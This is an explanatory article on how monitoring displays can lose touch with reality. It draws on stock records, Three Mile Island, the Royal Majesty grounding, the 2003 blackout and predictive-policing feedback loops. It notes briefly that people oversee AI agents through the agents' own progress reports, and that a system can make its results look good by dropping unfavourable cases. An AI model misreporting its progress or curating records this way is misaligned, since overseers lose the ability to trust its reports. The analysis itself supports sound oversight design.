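# When monitoring displays reflect the automated system instead of the world

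## What does a monitoring display show, and how can it lose touch with the world?

A monitoring display is any screen, light, chart, alarm or report that a person uses to follow an automated system. Pilots watch an autopilot through cockpit instruments, control-room staff watch a power station through lamps and gauges, and a shop manager watches an automatic ordering system through a dashboard of stock levels. Software developers increasingly watch AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) through the agents' own progress reports. In each case, the computer does the moment-to-moment work while the person watches and steps in when something seems wrong.

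Monitoring only works if the display follows the underlying state, meaning what is actually true in the world. But the automated system usually supplies some of the data behind its own display, and sometimes all of it. A fault in the system can therefore corrupt the display that people rely on to catch it. The display may still show plausible numbers, so people don't investigate as they would if the screen went blank.

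Shop stock is a good first example because the underlying state is very simple (the number of jars on a shelf), the automation is decades old, and researchers have gone into stores and counted the stock.

### From the shelf to the manager

Information about the jars reaches the manager through a sensor, a record, a calculation and the display, and the manager then has to understand it. Some of the information can be lost at any of these steps.

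In most shops the sensor is a barcode scanner. It registers a jar when a clerk books in a delivery and again when a cashier sells it, but not when someone steals it, drops it or leaves it on the wrong shelf. Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, call unnoticed theft, damage and spoilage "unknown stock loss", and they single it out because it only pushes the record in one direction, leaving it higher than the actual stock.

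Record-keeping also adds errors. Cashiers are under pressure to be quick, so one who is handed three similar products at the same price may scan one of them three times. The stock figure for that product then falls too far, while the figures for the other two don't change. Many stores don't count their stock daily, so the computer calculates each day's figure by adding deliveries to yesterday's figure and subtracting sales. The result doesn't account for anything the formula leaves out. The dashboard may then show only a green "in stock" label, with no indication of the number's age, origin or uncertainty.

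The last link is a person, and the usual vocabulary for describing it comes from research on pilots. Pew's *An Introduction to the Concept of Situation Awareness* draws on the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Pew gives an example of failure at the level of understanding. An airliner crew took off from Detroit without setting the flaps. They noticed that the aircraft was in trouble, but they had recently received an alert about windshear (a sudden change in the wind), so they mistook the symptoms for windshear and responded to that, and the aircraft crashed.

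The shop manager fails in a different way. She sees a five on the screen, works out that five jars will last two and a half days, and expects an order to go out soon. Her reasoning is sound at every level, but all her conclusions about the shelf are wrong. Pew distinguishes between the awareness experts would ask for if they could study a situation at leisure, the part of it a person could practically obtain from well-designed sources, and what the person actually knows. Training and effort help an inattentive manager know more of what she could obtain, but they do little for a manager who carefully reads a bad source.

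Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is more than another name for good performance. Pew, who reports that view, takes a middle position. He thinks general skills may exist, but that nobody can define the awareness a person needs without first asking what the particular situation demands. For a display, that means asking which facts about the world its user has to know.

### Measured, inferred and commanded values

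The numbers on a screen come about in different ways, and the screen rarely marks which is which.

A measured value comes from a sensor or a count and responds to the underlying state. Kang and Gershwin wrote their paper in connection with an MIT project to put a radio tag on every product, so that tag readers in the store could count the stock directly and give a measured value. The ordinary stock record is an inferred value, which a computer calculates from other data and assumptions. The assumption here is that stock leaves the shop only through the till. A commanded value shows what the system ordered, whether or not it happened. For example, "Twelve jars arriving tomorrow" stays on the screen even if the lorry has broken down.

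None of these is bad in itself. A scale can stick, and a careful calculation can beat a cheap sensor.

People check how well a system is doing by comparing it with ground truth, the record of what really happened. For stock, ground truth is a physical count, which people make and sometimes get wrong. In *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025) describe a 1960 study of a US government supply facility in which around 80% of the discrepancies came from the procedures meant to correct them.

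### Five jars on the record, none on the shelf

Suppose a shop sells two jars of one brand of coffee a day. Its ordering system forecasts daily demand as the average of the last ten days' sales. Deliveries arrive the morning after an order, so the system sets its reorder point at one day's forecast demand plus a safety margin of two jars, or four jars in total. When recorded stock is four jars or fewer, the system orders a case of twelve.

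A delivery brings both the shelf and the record to 15 jars. Over the next five days customers buy ten jars, and five more disappear without passing the till. The shelf is now empty, but the record shows 15 − 10 = 5, one above the reorder point, so no order goes out. The next day nobody can buy the coffee, so the record stays at five.

| | Shelf has just emptied | 5 days later | 10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
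| Jars on the shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jars on the record | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sales in the last ten days | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Forecast, jars a day | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reorder point | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Dashboard | In stock | In stock | In stock |

The problem gets worse with time. At the start, the record would have to fall by one jar to trigger an order, but ten days later it would have to fall by three. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects its own later input. Here the output is the decision whether to order, and the input is the sales figures. A decision not to order guarantees that there will be no sales to learn from.

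Kang and Gershwin call this trap a replenishment freeze. Their equations for the record and for the real stock, put into words, are:

- record tomorrow = record today + deliveries − sales
- shelf tomorrow = shelf today + deliveries − sales − unseen losses

Subtract one line from the other, and deliveries and sales cancel:

- gap tomorrow = gap today + unseen losses

Day-to-day trade therefore never closes the gap between the record and the shelf. Once the shelf is empty, the recorded stock equals the gap. If the gap is larger than the reorder point and no delivery is on its way, ordering stops until somebody intervenes. In the coffee example, the gap is five and the reorder point is four.

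The table contains two faults that are easy to confuse. The stock figure is wrong, and anyone who looks at the shelf can see that. The forecast is correct by the tenth day, when the system predicts zero sales and the shop sells nothing, but only because the system has left the shelf empty. A prediction's effect on the outcome it predicts is called performativity. A chart of forecast accuracy would show the error shrinking from two jars a day to zero. A better scanner at the till would not fix this, since the sales figures are already correct. The shop has no record of the people who wanted coffee and left without it. In other settings, a system can make its results look just as good by altering the records, for instance by dropping the cases that would count against it.

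Retail analysts know that sales understate demand whenever a shop runs out, and they have methods to correct for it. Many of these methods require knowing when the shelf was empty, and the stock record can be wrong about that. Mersereau (2015), in *Demand Estimation from Censored Observations with Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, showed that a firm that ignores the uncertainty in its stock records will, under typical assumptions about the errors, systematically underestimate demand. For one product category at a major US retailer, *Estimating Lost Sales for Substitutable Products with Uncertain On-Shelf Availability* puts lost sales at about 3.0% using a method that does not rely on the stock record, and at 0.2% when the record is used to determine what was on the shelf. The 3.0% is also inferred, since nobody counted the lost sales directly. But the difference is in the direction the coffee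 example would suggest, because a record that misses empty shelves also misses the sales lost while they were empty.

### How often stock records are wrong

Errors of this kind are common. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found 65% of them inaccurate. Kang and Gershwin used data from an unnamed global retailer that counts everything in its stores at least once a year. In the average store, the record matched the count exactly for only 51% of product lines, and the best store managed 70 to 75%. Allowing errors of up to five units raises the average to 76%, which leaves about one product line in four off by six or more.

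A wrong record doesn't always mean an empty shelf, though, because records can be too low as well as too high. Rekik and colleagues studied about 24,000 products in 11 British stores of one grocery chain. Here too, about 65% had a wrong record. The median error was four units where the record was too low and three where it was too high. When the record is too low, the system orders more than the store needs, which costs money but leaves a surplus that staff can see. When it is too high, the system orders late or not at all.

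Kang and Gershwin also describe a check on how fast the error builds up. The retailer and one of its suppliers chose the supplier's best-selling product in dozens of North American stores and set the records to match the shelves. Observers then counted the product by hand every week for eight weeks. At the end, the shelves held less than the records showed, by an average of 5% of the quantity sold.

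To see how much demand such a drift could leave unmet, they simulated one product over a year, with average demand of ten units a day, a three-day wait for deliveries and a reorder point of 41. They ran each setting 500 times. With no unseen losses, 0.5% of demand went unmet. When one unit vanished for every hundred that customers wanted, 17% went unmet, and at 2.4 units per hundred, more than half did. Surprisingly, faster deliveries made the problem worse. A shop that gets its deliveries at once can work with a lower reorder point, so a smaller gap is enough to stop it from reordering. With instant delivery, the same loss of one unit per hundred left three quarters of demand unmet.

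Those numbers are probably not typical of real shops, because in the model nobody corrects the record all year, whereas real staff walk past empty shelves and can notice the error.

 

DeHoratius and Raman used a simulation based on data from real stores to estimate that freezing costs about 1% of sales. According to Rekik and colleagues, DeHoratius and Raman suspected that the true loss was higher.

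Rekik and colleagues then looked for lost sales in the field. After a full stock count, sales across the store rose by about 11% over the first two months. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from one matched pair of small city-centre shops. A team also tidied the stores and put misplaced goods back before each count, which might have raised sales even without any change to the records. But the whole rise came from products whose recorded stock had been too high. Tidying alone is unlikely to have raised sales of only those products, whereas the end of a freeze would.

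### Would the figure change?

A useful test for any number on a display is whether it would change if the underlying state changed. If someone takes a jar off the shelf and hides it, the stock record doesn't change, and neither do the green label and the line about twelve jars arriving tomorrow. A radio-tag reader's count would drop. If someone empties the shelf altogether, sales fall to zero within a day, so the sales figure is a better guide than the stock figure to whether the shelf is empty.

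Kang and Gershwin based a remedy on that. After any day without a sale, the manager resets the stock record to zero and ordering starts again. In their model, the chance that no customer wants the product on a given day is below one in a million, so a day without sales almost certainly means an empty shelf. For a product that sells once a fortnight, such a day is almost no evidence of one. *Retail Inventory Management When Records Are Inaccurate* offers a more general method, which replaces the single stock figure with a probability for each possible stock level and updates those probabilities as sales come in. The stock level is still inferred, but the estimate responds to an empty shelf.

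Whether a display responds to a change in the world depends on which change is meant. A shop's stock record changes when a customer buys a jar, but not when a jar leaves without passing the till. In a busy shop the record changes all day, which makes it look like a measurement.

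## How can a command, a calculation or an old value appear as a measurement?

In the coffee example, "Twelve jars arriving tomorrow" is a commanded value, and a manager who thinks about it will realise that the lorry could break down. A commanded value is more misleading when it appears where people expect a measured one. That happened on 28 March 1979 in a control room at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

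### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, water under high pressure cooled the reactor. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve was supposed to open, release some of it and close again. On the morning of the accident, the valve opened correctly but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and the leak went on for over two hours.

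If the valve had closed properly, the control system would have sent the same signal and the light would have looked the same. The light therefore gave information only about the control system. Information about the valve would have required a sensor on the valve itself.

The plant had added the light because the valve had stuck open once before, about a year earlier, but the light could not show whether the valve was stuck open.

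The operators had other evidence, but some of it was no longer informative. A hot outlet pipe is a sign that a relief valve is leaking, and the plant's procedures required staff to shut a second valve, the block valve, once the pipe passed 130°F. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that the pipe had been well above that temperature for weeks and nobody had shut the block valve. The operators also lacked adequate information about how hot the pipe should get after the relief valve opened. For both reasons, a high reading that morning didn't seem unusual.

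The light alone would not have wrecked the reactor, because emergency pumps started automatically and would have replaced the lost water. But the operators cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. They were watching the water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the relief valve, and worried that the whole system was filling up. That level was measured, but the operators were using it to infer how much water the system held, and the core was running short. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. In 1977, a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with the same make of reactor, and the operators there had also interfered with the pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% power and the block valve was shut after about 20 minutes, with no serious consequences.

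### The *Royal Majesty* changes from measurement to calculation

The light at Three Mile Island never showed a measurement of the valve. The display on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* showed a measured value at first, but it looked the same after the source changed.

The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. A little over 34 hours later it ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. (All miles here are nautical.) The sea was calm and visibility was at least ten miles, but the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. This account comes mainly from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

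A GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals and passed it to the autopilot, which used it to steer along a programmed route. The bridge console showed the ship on a map laid over the radar picture. When the receiver lost the satellite signals, it switched to dead reckoning, which starts from the last known position and adds the distance and direction travelled since, taken from the speed log and the compass. This method leaves out any movement the instruments don't register, in particular sideways drift caused by wind and current.

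About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna separated at its connection. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and had disappeared permanently by 13:12. From then on the receiver inferred the position, but displayed it in digits of the same size and format as before. The only signs of the change were a series of chirps lasting one second in total, like those of a wristwatch, and the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type on a screen about three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

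The autopilot could have detected the change too. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to Raytheon, which made the receiver, explains why it didn't. The industry's data standard had no mode code for a receiver that was using dead reckoning, so Raytheon kept the GPS label on the data and set a flag in every message to "invalid". STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, did not expect dead-reckoned positions under a GPS label. It assumed that a failed receiver would send blank fields or a position that had stopped changing, and it did not program the autopilot to read the flag. The NTSB held that STN Atlas should have used the flag, since the company claimed compatibility with the standard that contained it.

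### Why the position alarm stayed silent

The autopilot had a further safeguard against bad position data. It kept its own dead reckoning and compared this with each position from the receiver. If the difference was within a set limit, the autopilot accepted the receiver's position, corrected its course and restarted its reckoning from there. If the difference was larger, it sounded a loud alarm. The crew could set the limit anywhere from 10 to 990 metres, and on this voyage it was 200 metres.

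The comparison works if the receiver is using satellites. Once the receiver changed to dead reckoning, it was using the same compass and speed log as the autopilot. In words, the three positions were:

- receiver's position = last satellite position + movement according to compass and log
- autopilot's position = last accepted position + movement according to compass and log
- true position = last satellite position + movement according to compass and log + drift

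The last accepted position was essentially the last satellite position, so the first two lines agree. The drift appears only in the third line, and neither side of the comparison measured it, so the alarm would not have sounded however far the ship drifted. This is a simple case of common-source error, in which several sources share a mistake because they depend on the same input.

A second alarm was meant to sound if the ship strayed from its programmed track. It also used the receiver's position, which the autopilot was steering to keep on the track.

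How soon could a true position have revealed the error? The ship drifted about 17 miles in the 33.2 hours between the final loss of signal and the grounding:

- 17 miles ÷ 33.2 hours ≈ 0.51 knots
- 0.51 knots ≈ 950 metres an hour ≈ 16 metres a minute
- 200 metres ÷ 16 metres a minute ≈ 13 minutes

At the average rate, the gap would have passed 200 metres at around 13:25 on 9 June, 33 hours before the ship hit the shoal. This assumes that somebody compared a true position from an outside source with the uncorrected track. In normal use the autopilot restarts its reckoning from each good fix, so the drift never builds up. The receiver's satellite positions were accurate to within 100 metres, so an alarm might have come 6 to 19 minutes after the gap began to open. The drift also varied. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have raised a current of 0.32 knots, and the wind's push on the ship's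 tall sides added to the drift. At 0.32 knots alone, the gap would have reached 200 metres after about 20 minutes, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate.

### A wrong buoy in the right place

The officers plotted the ship's position by hand on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, and he looked at the chart and the radar map when he visited the bridge. But the officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, which also supplied the position on the radar map. The chart and the map therefore agreed, and the hourly plots added no information about where the ship was.

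The chart room also had a receiver for Loran-C, an older system that fixes a position from radio stations on land. That receiver gave the correct position at the place where the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because at the average rate of drift the GPS position was already about 14 miles off by 17:00. The NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C had malfunctioned and concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that the latitudes on the two receivers never differed by more than about 5 minutes of arc, while the difference in longitude grew steadily to about 25 minutes. An officer who glanced only at latitude might have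 seen little wrong for many hours.

The ship's route into Boston passed a buoy called BA, which the chief officer was expecting early that evening. At about 18:45 a target appeared on the radar at the expected time, distance and bearing, and it coincided with the buoy's position on the map. The target passed down the ship's left side at about 19:20. The chief officer couldn't see which buoy it was because of the glare from the setting sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed BA.

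The buoy taken for BA was probably a different one, called AR. The NTSB considered it a coincidence that AR appeared when and where BA was expected. AR lies 15 miles west-southwest of BA. If the position error grew at its average rate, the ship was about 15 miles west-southwest of its displayed position by 19:20. The error happened to match the distance between the buoys, so an observation independent of the GPS seemed to confirm the displayed position.

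After that, the evidence suggested that the ship was off course. The second officer took over at 20:00. From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. At 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position roughly 17 miles from where the officer believed he was, though the NTSB could not establish that he heard the call and did not fault him for not responding. The next buoy, BB, never appeared, but when the master asked about it, the second officer said that he had seen it. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

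After 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line points out that if the ship had been in its lane, a chart would have shown no shallow water there. The officer took no action. At 22:20 the ship swerved unexpectedly, and five minutes later it was aground. The NTSB wrote that the officers had, in effect, been "sailing the map display".

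### What would have caught the error

The NTSB's findings name several checks, which would have worked at very different times.

| Check | On this voyage | When it could have warned the officers |
|---|---|---|
| Loud alarm on the GPS receiver | Installer had not connected it | Soon after leaving Bermuda |
| "Invalid" flag in the data | Autopilot did not read it | At the change to dead reckoning |
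| Comparison of GPS with Loran-C | Officers did not make it deliberately, and the autopilot could not | Before or during the approach to the coast |
| Buoys, lights and shallow water | Officers misidentified or dismissed them | The last three hours |
| Radar on its 12-mile range | Only one radar was on, set to 6 miles | During the last watch |
| Depth alarm | Set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3 | Perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding |

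The NTSB concluded that the depth alarm would have alerted the second officer in time to act. It was less certain about two other measures. The accident "may have been avoided" if the autopilot had compared two independent receivers and sounded an alarm when they disagreed, and a systematic study of how the bridge equipment could fail, like those aircraft designers carry out, would "probably" have exposed the weaknesses in advance. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Chamber of Shipping called the event a single-point, "silent" failure because one loose cable had disabled the navigation and no alarm had followed.

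Professional Mariner argues that the NTSB put too much weight on automation and too little on basic seamanship. In its view, the main cause was the failure to use all the available information, since a routine check of the depth, the Loran-C or a longer radar range would have exposed the problem. That criticism is fair for the last watch. For most of the voyage, however, the ship was in open ocean, with no buoys, lights or shoal to see, so the officers depended on the receivers in the chart room. Nothing on the console gave them a reason to go and check those receivers.

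When the GPS had failed briefly on earlier voyages, the map had usually jumped about and the loud position alarm had sounded. The officers had come to expect those signs of a failure. This time the map stayed steady and the alarm did not sound, so the GPS appeared to be working.

### Silence in the Ohio control room

An alarm may be silent because all is well or because it has stopped working. The two cases look identical, and confusion between them contributed to the blackout across parts of the northeastern United States and Canada on 14 August 2003.

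The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. Its operators watched the grid through a computer system that collected readings from power lines and substations and raised an alarm when something changed or went out of bounds. The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout reconstructed the afternoon's events in *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of its 2003 interim report.

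| Time | Grid and computers | FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm software stalls | Last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm or log entry |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about that line | Operators have no record of the event |
| 14:41 | Main server fails and the backup takes over, with the alarm software still stalled | No alarms |
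| 14:54 | Backup server fails | Screens slow down and charts go flat |
| 15:05 | Another major line fails after touching a tree | No alarm |
| 15:08 | Support staff restart the main server | Alarms remain frozen |
| 15:42 | Support staff learn that the alarms are dead | An operator tells them |
| 16:06 | Loss of the Sammis–Star line sets off the uncontrolled cascade | |

From 14:14 to 15:42, the support staff did not know that the alarms had failed. An operator's log contains an entry about lost alarms at 14:14, but the task force could not tell whether he wrote it then or added it later. Operators have too many readings to watch each one, so they rely on alarms to know where to look. That afternoon they took the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing had changed.

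The control room's strip charts, on which pens draw a reading onto a moving roll of paper, also showed stale data. After both servers failed, the paper kept moving but many of the pens stayed at the last valid measurement and drew a straight line, which was harder to notice than a stopped roll would have been. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines. The screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds but at times took as long as 59 seconds, so an operator could also be looking at a reading there that was almost a minute old.

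The restart at 15:08 led to another false reassurance. The alarm program was running but not producing any alarms. The support staff's diagnostics checked only whether the computer and the expected programs were running. They all were, so the staff concluded that the repair had worked. Nobody asked the operators whether their alarms had come back.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a 2004 report by the North American Electric Reliability Council, attributes the blackout partly to the lack of any system to detect alarm failures. A regular "still working" signal from the alarm software, with a warning when it stopped, would have let people tell whether the alarms had failed or there was simply no problem on the grid.

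Apart from the alarms, the computer system generally went on collecting valid readings and sending them to neighbouring organisations. An operator who knew about the failure could have checked the screens by hand, though slowly. People outside the control room phoned in with news that contradicted the operators' picture, but the operators did not know which information was current and which was old. According to The Register (2004), which quotes the official report, they discounted calls about worsening conditions because they trusted their own systems.

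Overgrown trees, not the failed alarms, brought down the lines. FirstEnergy also did not routinely calculate what would happen if it lost another line, so its operators might not have responded correctly even with working alarms. The task force judged that by about 15:46 the only possible remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and that even this may have been too late. An alarm for the line that failed at 15:05 would have given the operators about 40 minutes to act before then.

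### Status pages that fail with the service

Cloud providers publish status pages that show customers whether each service is working. Customers usually have no other view into the provider's machines. If the page relies on the service it describes, one failure can stop the service and keep the page from updating.

On 28 February 2017, an Amazon employee working on S3, a storage service that many websites depend on, mistyped part of a command and removed more servers than intended. S3 failed across a large region. According to Amazon's account of the outage, staff could not update the status of individual services on the dashboard for about the first two hours because the tool for doing so depended on S3. The company posted updates on Twitter and in a text banner on the dashboard instead. It later changed the tool to run across several regions.

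Google had the same kind of problem on 12 June 2025, when a fault in the software that checks requests to its cloud services caused failures around the world. According to Google's incident report, the first notice on its status page appeared about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the page's infrastructure. Some customers also lost their own monitoring, which they may have regarded as a second source, because it ran on Google's cloud.

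A status light can also stay green during an outage because nobody is monitoring the part that failed. Cory Minton of Splunk, a company that sells monitoring software, told the trade publication IT Brew that dashboards stay green because organisations monitor only some of the infrastructure that delivers a service. Minton has a commercial interest in more monitoring. More sensors do help with such gaps, but not with a shared failure, where the sensors' readings have to travel through the part that failed.

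### When a blank becomes a number

When data is missing, a display's designer can have the software leave a gap or fill in a default value so that everything downstream keeps working. A gap can cause a crash, as in the Google outage, which started when new data with unintended blank fields reached software that could not handle them. A default avoids the crash, but the person looking at the screen may not be able to tell it from a measurement.

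An instrument on the *Royal Majesty* seems to have done this. A logger printed the ship's course and speed using data from the GPS receiver. After the antenna failed, it printed a speed of 12.7 knots and courses that alternated between 197° and 000°, while the ship was heading about 336°. It was still printing 12.7 knots when the ship reached Boston on 12 June, although the ship had been stuck on a shoal for almost 24 hours along the way.

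The NTSB's report does not explain where the numbers came from, beyond the cruise line's statement that the odd courses resulted from the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. The numbers fit a stored default better than a stale reading. The last speed before the first loss of signal was 22.3 knots, and the logger then printed 12.7. When the signal briefly returned, the logger printed 21.3, and when the signal was lost again, it went back to 12.7. A frozen reading would have stayed near 21 or 22. The 197° course had also appeared at the pier in Bermuda, just after the receiver was switched on.

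The logged speed, which averaged 13.87 knots over the ten hours before the grounding, was also believable on its own. But the course was plainly wrong, and anyone who compared it with the compass could have seen that.

Under the version of the standard that the receiver used, the most common way to mark missing data was to leave the field empty. If the receiver had sent empty position fields, the autopilot would have switched to its own dead reckoning and highlighted the change on all its displays, including the radar. The ship would still have drifted, because the autopilot would have used the same compass and log, but the officers would have known that the position they saw was a calculation.

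Defaults can also be built into a model, where they are harder to see. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the regional grid coordinator, MISO, was using a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the network to work out conditions across the grid. The model needed the status of each line, but nobody had yet set up an automatic link to supply it for two of them. Both lines were out of service, but the model treated them as working.

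Here the default produced visible errors rather than a healthy-looking display. The program could not reconcile the measured flows of electricity with a network that included the disconnected lines, so it gave results with a large error or no solution at all. According to the task force, staff searching for the cause corrected the first line's status at about 13:00, but an analyst forgot to turn the program's automatic schedule back on. When a colleague suspected the second line at 15:09, a MISO operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. At about 15:29 the operator phoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that it had been out since 14:02. MISO's tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

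## What happens when an automated system decides which cases are recorded?

A record can give a false picture of the world even when every entry in it is correct. This happens when an automated system steers people towards some cases and away from others, because people mostly record what they were sent to look at. The coffee shop had accurate sales figures but no record of the customers who left without coffee. Police forces, banks, courts and hospitals can have the same gap in their records, and they rarely have anything as visible as an empty shelf that could alert an employee to it.

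### Patrols in Oakland

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will occur, and police send extra patrols to those places. Officers log the crimes they come across on patrol, and the software uses those records for its next forecast.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined what this could do to drug policing in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about their drug use, which provides information that doesn't come from the police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

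Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

In that run, the patrols added nothing to the records. For a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers find more crime where they spend more time, so they raised the recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and fed the new figures back into the algorithm. Its forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. A police commander comparing the forecasts with the records would have found that the records supported them, even though drug use had not changed.

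The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation doesn't measure how strong the effect is in a real city. Critics also objected that people don't always use drugs where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, not dealing. It also points out that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. That is right, because the second run only requires that patrols find extra crime and that the software learn from it.

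### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled predictive policing with one police officer, two districts and an urn containing red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The urn therefore both records discovered crimes and determines how likely the officer is to patrol each district.

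Suppose the urn starts with ten red balls for A and ten black balls for B, and a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. On the first day the officer draws black, goes to B and finds a crime. The urn now holds ten red balls and eleven black, so the chance of visiting B the next day rises from 50% to 52.4%. On the second day the officer draws red and finds nothing in A, so the urn stays the same. On the third day the officer draws black and finds another crime in B, and the chance of visiting B rises to 54.5%. Any crimes in A on the first and third days added no balls to the urn because the officer was in B.

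These few days involved some luck, but there is also a steady drift underneath:

- new red balls : new black balls = (red balls × 10%) : (black balls × 11%)

When the urn is evenly split, new balls for A and B arrive in the ratio 10 to 11, which is the true ratio of crime. But these balls slightly increase B's share of the urn, which sends more patrols to B, and later balls then favour B by more than the crime rates justify. The ratio of A to B among the new balls is always 10/11 of the ratio in the urn, so the urn has no stable mixture. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two districts have exactly the same crime rate, the urn settles on a random mixture. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

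This runaway can take a very long time, though. With ten balls of each colour at the start and average luck, B has twice as many balls as A only after about 30,000 recorded crimes, which would take one officer working every day almost 800 years. When crime rates are this close, early luck matters much more than the eventual runaway. The runaway is faster when the districts' crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn with Oakland's two busiest regions for drug crime, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 days, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to the busier region, although the estimated crime rates justified sending only 56.7% there.

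Their correction is to draw a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and to add the new ball only if the second has a different colour from the first. If 90% of the balls are red, the officer visits A nine days out of ten but discards 90% of the crimes found there. In B, the officer discards only 10%. The heavier patrolling and the heavier discarding cancel out:

| District A's share of the urn | A's share of new balls, original rule | A's share of new balls, corrected rule |
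|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 47.6% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 47.6% |

District A's true share of crime is 10/21, or 47.6%. Under the corrected rule, the new balls match that share however lopsided the urn has become, so the urn's contents gradually move back toward it.

A police department could apply the same filter to the data going into its existing software without changing the software. When Ensign and colleagues tried this on PredPol's algorithm, its forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio. The filter corrects for how often officers visit each district, but it assumes that a patrol's chance of discovering crime reflects the real crime rate. It therefore does not correct for offences that officers overlook in one district but would log in another.

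### Crimes that residents report

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) replied that most predictive policing software relies on crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and robbery, rather than on arrests. Victims can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby.

In the urn, a reported crime adds a ball for a district even when the officer is somewhere else, which greatly changes how patrols are divided. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives district A 46.4% of patrols in the long run, close to its correct share of 47.6%. The error grows when the districts differ more in crime or when discovered crimes count for more.

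This reassurance depends on residents of both districts reporting the same proportion of crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which reporting rates varied by district. The software predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes, regardless of the actual crime rate.

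Brantingham and colleagues also studied real arrests in a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty small boxes to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day, and the officers didn't know which. The racial and ethnic make-up of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

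In the Southwest division, arrests inside the boxes rose from 102 on the analyst's days to 208 on the algorithm's days. But reported crimes in the boxes also roughly doubled, because the algorithm picked places with more crime, so arrests per crime barely changed (10.3% on the analyst's days and 10.7% on the algorithm's). In the Foothill division, arrests per crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5%.

The trial is good evidence that this algorithm did not make arrests more biased than an analyst's map would have done. It is weaker evidence about feedback loops, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so a slow distortion of the records would probably have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arrests were biased under both conditions, and they warn against extending the result to software that uses arrests or crimes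 that police have discretion over. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, several of the researchers who wrote the trial's original 2015 report had a financial stake in PredPol.

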